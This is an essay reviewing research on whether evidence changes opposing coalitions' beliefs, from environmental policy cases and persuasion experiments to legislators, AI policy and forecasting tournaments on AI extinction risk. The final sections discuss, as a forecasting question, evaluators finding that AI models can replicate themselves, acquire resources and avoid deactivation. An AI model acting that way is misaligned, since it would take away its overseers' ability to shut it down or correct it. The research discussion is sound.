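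Some of the rivals' beliefs were closer together in the collaborative period than in the adversarial one, but participants were no more likely to rely on science. There is therefore little sign that scientific evidence brought their beliefs closer. Weible and Sabatier nonetheless describe a long-term shift toward science in the area and take it as a sign of learning, which is more hopeful than the questionnaires alone justify. They also warn that beliefs may have changed because different people were taking part.

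The sociologist Carol Weiss argued in 1977 that research builds up slowly in decision makers' minds, and Weible concludes from her work that a single study or report rarely has much effect on political actors' beliefs. If this is right, researchers are unlikely to find a single report that changed an opponent's mind.

### The Northwest Forest Plan

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the timber industry and environmentalists fought over the old forests of the Pacific Northwest and the owls that lived in them. In 1993, President Clinton convened a team of scientists to write a plan for more than 20 million acres of federal forest. The resulting Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 put species conservation ahead of timber production and included a program to test its assumptions. Under the advocacy coalition framework, moderate conflict and plenty of science should have made this a good setting for learning.

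*Policy-Oriented Learning Among National Forest Stakeholders in the Pacific Northwest* (Lange, 2016) draws on interviews with 20 people who had been involved in the region's forest policy since at least the late 1980s. One coalition cared most about preserving forests, another cared most about producing timber, and a third wanted agencies to have wide discretion to apply scientific expertise. Sixteen of the 20 people had revised at least one policy belief. Lange's percentages imply that 14 revised a secondary belief, seven revised a policy core belief and five did both. Secondary beliefs changed more often, as the framework predicts, but more than a third of the interviewees revised a policy core belief.

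People who had changed their beliefs said that scientific information was not a major influence. Most credited the resolution of conflicts, experience of how the policy worked in practice, or what they saw happening to the environment and to society. It is hard to know how far to trust these explanations. If research influences people gradually, they may absorb a good deal of it without being able to name a study that changed their minds. They may also have encountered the science indirectly, since scientists designed the plan whose effects they were watching. But people looking back over 20 years may exaggerate how open-minded they have been. Changing their beliefs also did not necessarily bring them closer to their opponents' views.

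### Oil and gas in Colorado

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil and gas by cracking rock with high-pressure fluid. In Colorado it has set energy companies against environmental groups. *When does science persuade (or not persuade) in high‐conflict policy contexts?* (Heikkila, Weible and Gerlak, 2020) uses surveys from 2015 and 2017 of people engaged in the debate. It distinguishes three responses to scientific information: changing a policy position, maintaining it, and reinforcing it.

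People most often maintained or reinforced their positions. Whether they changed depended on how they perceived the risks, how contentious they considered the issue, whom they dealt with and how much experience they had with science. This suggests that a report is unlikely to convert an opponent during a dispute, but people may still learn something narrower from it. A supporter of drilling might accept a new measurement of methane leaks and still support drilling, in which case a question about policy positions would show no change. Reinforcement is not necessarily a mistake either, since evidence that favors a position should make the people who hold it more confident.

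This narrower kind of movement had occurred earlier in Colorado, when the state changed its rules in 2011 on disclosing the chemicals used in fracking. Heikkila, Pierce and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding a Period of Policy Change*, coded documents that the competing organizations had published during the rulemaking. Industry and environmental groups differed in their beliefs about fracking itself and in whom they portrayed as heroes, victims and villains, but their beliefs about disclosure converged somewhat. Interviews suggested that learning was one cause of the new policy, along with a negotiated agreement, good timing and the efforts of policy entrepreneurs, people who invest heavily in promoting a particular change. Either side could accept disclosure without changing its view of whether fracking was safe.

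Equal expertise does not seem to be enough to make opponents agree. In a questionnaire study of Colorado's climate and energy policy, Weible and a co-author found that a large coalition supporting climate action and a smaller one opposing it reported similar levels of capacity. They still disagreed about the cause of climate change, its severity and what to do about it.

### Sarewitz on research that feeds a conflict

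The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) that research can worsen political disputes over nature because of an "excess of objectivity". Nature is so complicated that researchers can produce a very large number of sound facts about it, which nobody can combine into a complete picture. People with different values can therefore each assemble a respectable set of facts to support their own position, and more research gives both sides more facts to use.

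Sarewitz adds that scientific disciplines have values built into them. In one of his cases, oceanographers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography proposed to measure global warming by timing sounds sent long distances through the ocean, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature. Biologists and environmentalists feared that the noise would harm whales. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, studied the question and could neither confirm the danger nor rule it out. The oceanographers took the report as permission to go ahead, while the biologists thought it vindicated their opposition.

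Sarewitz's other main example is a dispute over genetically modified maize. In 2001 the ecologists David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported in *Nature* that engineered genes had entered native maize in Mexico, where growing such crops was banned. Wayne Parrott, who worked on the genetic engineering of crops, dismissed the study because its laboratory methods fell short of his field's standards. Allison Snow, who studied how genes spread among wild plants, also found flaws but thought that half of the paper was well supported. Sarewitz thinks the two could disagree without either being dishonest, because scientists trained to control the traits of a single crop tend to notice the intended benefits, while those trained to study ecosystems tend to notice unplanned effects.

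Sarewitz therefore recommends dealing with the conflict of values through politics first, after which science can help. He compares this to the 2000 presidential election, in which 537 votes separated the candidates in Florida and machines had failed to count more than 175,000 ballots. A newspaper's later recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rules for judging a valid ballot. The courts produced a result in 36 days that most people accepted, and Sarewitz doubts that a panel of technical experts could have done the same. A related article in Issues in Science and Technology, *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, adds that technical debate is a poor substitute for political debate because it tends to exclude people without scientific credentials.

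These cases are better evidence that research can fail to settle a dispute than that it makes one worse. The report on whales was inconclusive, so it gave neither side much reason to change its view of the danger. The two sides were divided over whether the oceanographers had to show that the experiment was safe or the biologists had to show that it was harmful. There is no sign that they would have been friendlier without the report.

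*The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) points out that the political controversy over climate change was more bitter than ever after 20 years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research. But the research may not have caused the bitterness. Governments tend to fund research on subjects people are already fighting about, and the article names other causes, including partisanship in Congress and the failure of the Copenhagen climate conference.

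In 2004, satellite readings showed less warming than thermometers on the ground. Sarewitz cited the mismatch as a credible fact available to people who doubted global warming, and predicted that resolving it would not resolve the controversy. Two years later, the US Climate Change Science Program reported that scientists had found and corrected errors in the satellite and balloon records, which removed the mismatch at the global scale. The wider controversy continued, as he had expected. But the research did take a factual argument away from one side, which is more than his account of an ever-growing supply of facts would suggest.

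### Where evidence had more effect

The clearest counterexample among these cases is German politicians' recent decision to clear munitions from the country's parts of the North and Baltic Seas. More than 1.6 million tons lie there, mostly left from the world wars. For *Beyond Belief*, Pechmann (2023) interviewed stakeholders and experts to find out why politicians had decided to act after almost 80 years. In the early 2000s, two coalitions opposed clearance, one defending the federal government and the other the states, because neither level of government wanted the responsibility. A small coalition of researchers, environmentalists and officials kept public attention on the problem. In the 2010s, new research showed that the munitions were harming the environment, and eventually all the major parties supported action.

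Pechmann concludes that the coalitions learned from each other, and that the case supports the framework's hypotheses about natural systems and quantitative data. Money also mattered, because maritime companies saw that clearance would be a large business, joined its supporters and offered a disposal platform at sea as a practical solution. In a later article, Pechmann and Hinkel find that cooperation can arise through negotiation, but also when coalitions dissolve, new actors arrive and beliefs align, according to Policy & Politics' *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (2026). The opponents of clearance had been avoiding a cost and a legal risk, so they did not have to give up a principle to accept the research.

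A comparison from Brazilian education suggests that data may matter more to policy change than a forum for discussing them. *ACF, learning and change* (Macedo, 2023) examines efforts between 2003 and 2022 to reduce inequality in basic education. Policy on income inequality changed substantially, with solid data but no dedicated forum, while policy on racial inequality had a forum but hardly any data and saw only minor changes. With only two cases, other explanations remain possible, such as greater political resistance on race, and opponents may not have changed their minds even where policy changed.

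Policy core beliefs also seem less fixed than the framework assumes. Seven of Lange's interviewees had revised a policy core belief, and the field study that Weible and Nohrstedt cite as a difficulty for the framework found opponents learning at that level. Neither result implies that technical evidence is the usual cause of such changes.

Scientists may have more influence when they change a subject's public image than when they try to persuade opponents. Weible recounts that scientists helped give nuclear power a good reputation after the Second World War, and policy changed only gradually for almost 20 years. In the 1960s, other scientists leaked safety concerns, which damaged that reputation and contributed to major changes in the industry in the 1970s.

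### Problems of measurement

Reviews of the research don't settle the question either. Weible and Nohrstedt report that results on learning between coalitions are mixed and that learning within them tends to reinforce existing beliefs, which fits what happened in Colorado. In *Learning our way out of environmental policy problems*, Gerlak and colleagues examined 163 articles published from 2004 to 2014 and criticized the field for vague definitions of learning, weak methods and too little variety in its cases. In *Learning About Learning in Contested Policy Contexts*, Gerlak, Heikkila and Weible describe the framework's research on learning as stagnant.

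The most basic problem is that few studies follow the same individuals over time. Suppose five members of a ten-person coalition rate a problem's severity at 2 out of 10 and the other five rate it at 6, for an average of 4. If three of the members who answered 2 retire and three people who answer 6 replace them, the average rises to 5.2 even though nobody has learned anything. Weible and Sabatier raise this possibility about Lake Tahoe.

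Departures can also hide learning. If two of a coalition's ten members are persuaded by the other side and leave, a researcher who later surveys only the remaining eight will find no change. Similar beliefs among people who work together are also hard to interpret. *Coevolution of Networks and Beliefs in U.S. Environmental Risk Policy* explains that this similarity can arise because people learn from their contacts or because they choose contacts who already agree with them.

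Studies that track people and coalitions together can help with both problems. One such study is *Changing Beliefs, Enduring Coalitions*, a chapter in the 2025 volume *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, edited by Jenkins-Smith and Weible. It analyzes policy beliefs and coalition structure over time. It is important to distinguish beliefs from structure because a coalition can keep its members and allies while their beliefs change. The volume also has a chapter on learning and uncertainty.

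Researchers also disagree about which changes in belief to count. In *Policy Learning and Information Processing*, Nowlin (2021) counts a change as learning only if it moves in the direction of the information. Under this rule, someone who reads an alarming report and becomes less worried has not learned, even if distrust of the source made that response reasonable. A survey that measures only whether people changed their positions would count this change.

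Finally, researchers tend to choose cases in which policy changed. The studies of Colorado's disclosure rule and of Germany's munitions both set out to explain a new policy, so they were likely to find some learning or agreement. *Advancing the Advocacy Coalition Framework's Theory and Methods on Major and Minor Policy Change* (Fullerton et al., 2023) reduces this problem by examining all 77 changes in Colorado's oil and gas policy from 2007 through 2017, but its sample still excludes cases in which both sides read the evidence and policy did not change.

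### How far the cases apply to AI

Colorado's disclosure rule is probably the most useful precedent. Opponents in AI policy might likewise agree on what developers must report about their tests while still disagreeing about whether the technology is dangerous. The whale dispute is a warning, because a safety evaluation can easily end the same way, finding no serious danger but unable to rule one out. A developer may take that result as permission to release a model, while a critic takes it as a reason to wait. They could avoid some of this conflict by agreeing beforehand on who bears the burden of proof.

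The munitions case suggests that companies which sell a remedy can strengthen the side that wants action. Cybersecurity firms and independent auditors could do the same in AI policy, although their financial interest would give skeptics a reason to distrust their evidence.

AI policy is also younger than most of these disputes. Scholars call a policy area nascent when its actors, beliefs and alliances have not yet settled. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, 2025) focuses on such areas. In a nascent area, a legislator who starts to support testing may be forming a first opinion, and it would be misleading to count that as an opponent's change of mind.

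The greatest difference between these cases and AI policy is how fast the subject changes. Seventeen years separated the two Lake Tahoe questionnaires, Lange's interviewees looked back over more than 20 years, and the Advocacy Coalition Framework assumes that understanding policy change takes at least a decade. The lake and the forests stayed recognizably the same over those periods. An AI developer can replace a model within months, so a finding about it may be out of date before opponents have finished arguing over the method. Skeptics can then dismiss an alarming result as a flaw that the next version will fix, and people worried about AI can dismiss a reassuring one because the next version will be more capable.

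Rapid change has some advantages. Repeated tests of successive models can reveal a trend, which is more relevant to forecasts than any single test. Researchers could also survey the same people before and after several important results in one year, so turnover would distort the comparison much less.

The role of experience may be a more serious limit on applying these cases to AI policy. Lange's forest interviewees said they had learned largely from living with a policy and seeing its effects. Legislators can learn about a disclosure law this way, and companies can learn from attempted break-ins. But nobody could revise a policy after human extinction, so people would have to rely on tests and forecasts for that risk. The interviewees seldom credited that kind of technical information with changing their minds.

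## Experiments and surveys with legislators and the public

In an experiment, the researcher decides who sees a piece of evidence and when, so neither turnover nor faulty memory can explain a change of mind. But most experiments last only minutes, and the participants have little at stake. Experiments also measure different outcomes. A legislator who clicks on a link about AI has engaged with the subject but may not have changed any belief, and one who has changed a belief may still vote the same way.

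### Polarization and parallel movement

The best-known evidence that facts drive opponents apart is the death-penalty experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), which Jern and colleagues reconstructed. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study on their own side more convincing and said their beliefs had moved further toward that side.

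Later research has supported the experiment's claim about biased assimilation much better than its claim about polarization. Biased assimilation means judging evidence that supports one's views to be stronger than evidence that contradicts them. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and end up rating them as weaker. This doesn't necessarily lead to polarization, in which opposing sides end up further apart, because a person can search an unwelcome study for faults, decide that it is poor, and still come away slightly less sure than before.

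Polarization has been harder to find. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found plenty of biased assimilation. They also found polarization on capital punishment, but only in people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed. Such reports are weaker evidence than measuring attitudes before and after, because someone who has mentally rebutted an opposing argument may feel more certain without having changed position. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes between moving from a moderate position to an extreme one and adopting a moderate position after having none. It concludes that the first, which is polarization in the ordinary sense, is real but infrequent.

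The political scientist Alexander Coppock ran 20 survey experiments for a doctoral dissertation (Coppock, 2016) and found that people changed their minds in small steps, in the direction of the information, whatever their ideology or initial beliefs. In most cases the change lasted at least 10 days. In the book that followed, *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues from a series of randomized trials that the "backfire" response, in which people move away from the information, is rare to nonexistent. The book's main claim is that everyone moves in the same direction by about the same amount.

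Results are similar when ordinary people argue with each other. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025) describes a study with more than 9,000 evaluations of arguments, in which about 30 percent of attempts at persuasion succeeded and about 11 percent moved people in the opposite direction. The researchers also questioned 500 people twice without showing them any argument, and found that the apparent backlash could not be distinguished from measurement error. Without such a comparison group, researchers can easily mistake random changes in people's answers for backlash.

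Parallel movement means that evidence persuades both camps without bringing them closer together. Suppose supporters of mandatory AI testing average 70 on a 100-point scale of support and opponents average 30. If a test report moves everyone up by 3 points, the gap is still 40. But a legislator who moves from 48 to 51 might now vote for the bill, so the report could still change policy.

### Ideology and resistance to evidence

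One side could still be more stubborn than the other. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether rigidity is especially common among conservatives, equally common on both sides, or concentrated at the political extremes. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together scholars who had published in favor of each position. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and agreed unanimously on only one, which was how little a person updates a belief in response to evidence.

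They then wrote matched pairs of political statements. In one pair, the first statement was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants saw one statement from each pair, rated its accuracy from 0 to 100, read that university research supported it, and rated it again. A pretest with about 2,000 people had helped the team choose sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally.

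The two studies had 6,181 American participants. Depending on the statement, 54 to 68 percent rated it as more accurate after seeing the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved by an average of 20 points and conservatives by 18. In the second, which recruited more people from the extremes, the averages were 15 and 13. People with more extreme politics moved less, but only by about 1 to 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extremity. Bowes and colleagues agreed on these numbers but accepted that other scholars might reasonably take them as support for either of two rival theories.

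These results make it hard to blame a failure to learn on one party's general closed-mindedness. They are weaker evidence about what happens when the source is itself in dispute, because Bowes and colleagues chose sources that both sides trusted. That choice removed one of the main obstacles to learning from AI evaluations, which often come from a company or an organization with a stake in the outcome. Every participant also saw supporting evidence, so some may have raised their ratings because they guessed that the researchers expected it. The second rating came soon after the first, so the study doesn't show whether anybody still held the new belief a week later.

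### Brazilian mayors and research findings

Politicians might resist evidence more than the public does because their careers depend on their positions, or less because a bad decision hurts them more. Two experiments in Brazil give fairly hopeful results. The first, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), recruited 764 municipal officials at conferences, about half of them mayors. The officials estimated how much an early-childhood program would improve children's test scores in their own town. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn the result of a real study, and were willing to pay the equivalent of about $36 on average. The researchers set the price at random, usually at zero, so officials who would not have paid much could also receive the result.

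Officials who saw a result moved their estimates toward it. They moved further for large studies than for small ones, though the difference was apparently smaller than Bayes' rule would require. It made no difference whether the study came from a rich country or a developing one. About a quarter of officials didn't change their estimates at all. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials gave more weight to results that confirmed their earlier views, but couldn't rule it out because their statistical estimates were too imprecise.

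The second experiment, which covered the mayors of 1,818 municipalities, measured whether research changed policy. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on trials showing that letters reminding people to pay their taxes raise payment. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. Attending the session had raised the probability by 10 percentage points, compared with a rate of 32 percent in the control group. Averaged over all the invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the gain was roughly 4 points.

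This is unusually strong evidence because it covers both beliefs and policy and lasted more than a year. But the mayors may have responded to hearing about the letters, or to the implied recommendation, more than to the trials. Reminder letters are also cheap and bring in money, and adopting them did not require mayors to concede anything to political opponents. The experiment shows that ignorance can hold back policy, but it is weak evidence about disputes in which both sides already know about the proposal and one has campaigned against it.

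### Danish councilors and unwelcome numbers

*Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, by Dahlmann and Petersen, discusses experiments that they and their colleagues carried out with 954 city councilors in Denmark. The researchers chose a question on which local politicians had entrenched positions: whether public bodies or private companies should provide public services. The councilors saw a table with the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users for two suppliers and had to pick the better performer. In the version about schools, 84 percent of parents were satisfied with one supplier and 75 percent with the other, but the councilors had to work out these percentages from the raw numbers.

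When the suppliers had neutral names such as "school A", about three-quarters of the councilors answered correctly, and their politics made no significant difference. When the labels were "public" and "private", between 84 and 98 percent answered correctly if the answer suited their views, but only 38 to 61 percent did if it clashed with them most strongly. When the private supplier was better, giving councilors five sets of figures that all pointed the same way, instead of one, widened the gap in correct answers between those whose views fitted the answer and those whose views did not from 28 to 50 percentage points. Most of the increase came from councilors whose views fitted the answer, who answered correctly more often, while the others hardly improved. The gap widened similarly when the public supplier was better, but that change was not statistically significant.

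Another Danish experiment tested whether people read more carefully when they have to justify themselves. Councilors and members of the public compared two providers of elder care. Some knew in advance that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed. The table shows the estimated share who picked the better provider.

| Group | Answer clashed most with their views | Answer fitted their views best |
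|---|---|---|
| Councilors, no justification | 57% | 92% |
| Councilors, justification required | 44% | 98% |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% |

Having to justify an answer made councilors more biased but seems to have made the public less biased, although the result for the public was only marginally significant. In a related experiment, councilors who had to write a justification spent about a fifth more time looking at the information, so lack of effort does not explain their bias. The effect came from councilors who had been in office for at least five years, and newly elected councilors showed none. Experienced politicians may treat a request for reasons as a request to defend their side.

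This casts some doubt on the idea that a forum will help opponents learn by making them answer each other. Whether they learn depends heavily on whose professional norms dominate the forum, because a politician who accepts an inconvenient result may look like a flip-flopper.

The Danish experiments tested whether councilors could read a table, not whether they changed their beliefs. The researchers told them that the figures were fictitious, so the councilors could learn nothing from them about real schools or care homes. Some may have answered from their general knowledge of public and private suppliers. That would be a mistake given the instructions, but it wouldn't prove that they would reject a genuine finding. Dahlmann and Petersen don't expect evidence to affect attitudes quickly, but they do expect it to eventually, because few politicians can remain credible if they deny unambiguous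 facts for years.

### State legislators and AI

The experiments on AI policy mostly measure attention, which comes before belief. For *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank in late 2021 to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, while others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control message only introduced the think tank. The messages also varied in whether they stressed economic and geopolitical competition or ethics and social impact.

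The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked on the material, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 5 percent of offices had responded to the control message, a 28 percent increase would mean that 6.4 percent responded to expert information.

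Legislators of both parties responded as readily to ethical concerns as to economic ones. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The second pattern fits the suggestion that officials are most open before they have taken a position. The experiment shows how to get legislators to look at evidence about AI, but it does not show what they think afterward. A click can come from an assistant, a supporter looking for arguments or an opponent preparing a reply. Schiff and Schiff call stories "just as persuasive as expert information", a stronger claim than clicks and registrations can support.

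The survey by Jacobson and colleagues followed up on this experiment, and their account of how AI became partisan helps explain why attention may not be enough. They identify four possible triggers of party conflict: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who speaks for the proposal, and which existing policy area it becomes part of. Advocates who want to avoid a fight can choose the policy area where their proposal will meet the least resistance, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. Credible academics helped keep early AI bills bipartisan, whereas civil rights groups or technology executives could make one party wary.

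Legislators may therefore respond very differently to the same technical finding depending on the policy area it is presented under. Suppose a test shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Presenting the result as a consumer protection issue would place it in an area where research on state legislatures has found partisan divides, while presenting it as a patient safety issue might avoid them. This is a plausible reading of the case studies, but they covered only regulations that had passed, and the survey questioned legislators only once. Neither can show whether an individual legislator would accept a finding under one description and reject it under another.

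### A public event on extinction risk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a more direct study of beliefs about AI. It surveyed the audience at a March 11, 2026 Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

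About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

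People who said they had known less about the subject changed their views more. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

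People had begun with similar estimates regardless of how familiar they were with the arguments, so the event left newcomers more worried than those who knew the arguments well. Two people account for the whole decline among the self-described experts, which is far too few to show that scrutiny reassures experts. The simplest explanation for the rest of the pattern is that people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. The pattern could also arise because the survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds may have concluded that they hadn't known much before.

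People's initial estimates did not significantly predict who would shift, which resembles Coppock's parallel movement. But the audience was already worried about AI. Its average starting estimate was about three times the 16.2 percent average among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It probably included few committed opponents of regulation. The study also had no comparison group, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two people running the study.

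The event presented arguments but no new test results, so it is evidence that an advocate can change the views of interested newcomers, at least briefly. The share who strongly agreed about the global priority rose from 73 percent before the event to 85 percent after it. This is a change in a stated policy view, and it is unknown whether anyone went on to support a particular law.

### From individuals to coalitions

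In all of these studies, participants read evidence that they might never have chosen themselves. Members of a coalition usually choose what they read or read what their allies send them, so they could diverge even if, as Coppock found, people move in the direction of the evidence they see. If supporters of regulation read mostly about alarming tests and opponents read mostly about exaggerated ones, the two groups will end up further apart without anyone resisting evidence.

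Experiments also usually end before a coalition can respond. In politics, a striking evaluation attracts rebuttals within days, and a half-persuaded member may hear from a trusted ally that the test was rigged. An effect that lasts 10 days in a survey may not survive those rebuttals. Participants also mostly answer in private. The Brazilian officials entered their estimates on a tablet and risked nothing by changing their minds, while a lobbyist or party leader who does so in public may lose donors or a job. Studies in which opposing forecasters argue with each other for weeks come closer to these conditions.

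An average change in opinion doesn't show which members of a coalition changed their minds. An average shift of 3 points might mean that every member moved by 3 points, or that a tenth of them moved by 30 and the rest not at all. If that tenth are the least committed members, the people who set the coalition's position may be as certain as before, but if a committee chair is among them, the chair's change of mind could lead to a change in the law.

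Researchers can better measure how evidence affects a group by questioning members who did not receive it themselves. Hjort and colleagues found that beliefs about reminder letters had changed among the mayors' tax officials as well as the mayors, so the information had spread within the municipality. In a comparable study of AI, researchers would brief members of some legislative caucuses but not others on the same evaluation. A year later, they would question colleagues who had missed the briefing and compare how the caucuses had voted.

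## Forecasting tournaments between AI skeptics and the concerned

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute gave people who disagreed about AI risk weeks or months to argue with each other, rather than the few minutes of a typical experiment. In their second study, they also asked participants to say in advance which findings would change their minds, and by how much.

### The 2022 tournament

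The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. They answered 172 questions about dangers to humanity and had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster.

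In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule, but less puzzling if they were seeking to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were. This is some evidence that the worried participants were seeking confirmation, but it doesn't show that the skeptics were more open-minded.

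Some readers doubted that the tournament was a fair test. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and could not have absorbed them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant said that discussion had declined as the tournament went on. The institute designed its next study partly to address such criticisms.

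### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this smaller project, which ran in April and May 2023. The team recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse of the population or world economy lasting at least a million years.

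The skeptics read essays making the case for worry, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for questions that might explain their disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

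| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the skeptics' mean fell, so the skeptics as a group did not clearly become more worried. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one kept the same estimate, and one only corrected a typo.

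Among the concerned, six lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of them went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because most of the field's leading figures had signed a public statement about the risk. Much of the convergence therefore came from news outside the project. These people were reassured by the political reaction to a more capable model, rather than by any test showing that the model was safe.

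One skeptic changed a forecast only to make it consistent with their own expectations. The skeptic thought there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upward, and realized that the current forecast must therefore be too low. The skeptic raised it tenfold, to 0.00001%. Dorst's argument implies the same check on predictable changes of opinion.

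### How to measure a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger disputed matter. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which would have an answer by about 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer were yes. The organizers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer were no, since a person's current estimate must equal the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of each answer.

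These numbers show how much a person should expect to learn from the answer, which Rosenberg and colleagues call the value of information. If C is the event in the question and U is the catastrophe, then

value of information = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

where D[q, p] = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is a measure of how far a new probability q is from the old probability p, with logarithms to base 10. A question has a high value if its answer is uncertain and would change the person's estimate a lot.

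Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. This person sees a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and would then go to 28 percent. Otherwise the person would go down to 15.7 percent. The two distances are 0.00797 and 0.00266, so

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 ≈ 0.0045

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth about 0.217 to the same person, so the question has about 2 percent of the maximum value. Even so, the answer would change the person's estimate by 4 to 8 percentage points. The question most valuable to each participant typically had 5 percent of the maximum value for the concerned and nearly 10 percent for the skeptics.

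### The evaluator question

Because a question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together, Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much learning the answer to each question should narrow the disagreement between a skeptic and a concerned participant, for all 121 such pairs. The best question was whether METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models for potential catastrophic risks, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Among the questions due to be resolved by 2030, one of two versions of this question ranked first for 49 of the pairs, while the next-best question ranked first for only seven.

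The pair in the middle of the ranking consisted of a skeptic and a concerned participant whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluator finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the evaluator doesn't find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
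| Chance that the evaluator finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

An alarming result would widen the pair's gap in percentage points, while a reassuring one would narrow it, almost entirely because Yael would worry less. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22 percent chance of the alarming result. Weighting the two outcomes by that forecast gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the researchers' own logarithmic measure of disagreement, the expected reduction is 5.35 percent.

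Even this small convergence depends on whose forecast of the test is right. If Yael's 31.5 percent is correct, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, but if Blake's 15 percent is correct, it falls to about 20.9. Only Blake has reason to expect the gap to narrow, because Blake thinks the evaluator will probably find nothing and Yael will then move toward Blake's view.

The 5 percent figure also understates how much an alarming result could affect skeptics. The median skeptic would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, if an evaluator found these abilities, but thought there was only a 1 percent chance of that happening. Because the calculation weights each change of mind by its probability, this large increase adds little to the expected convergence. Anyone with a very low estimate must consider a large proportional increase unlikely. A person at 0.1 percent, for example, cannot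 consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 1 percent.

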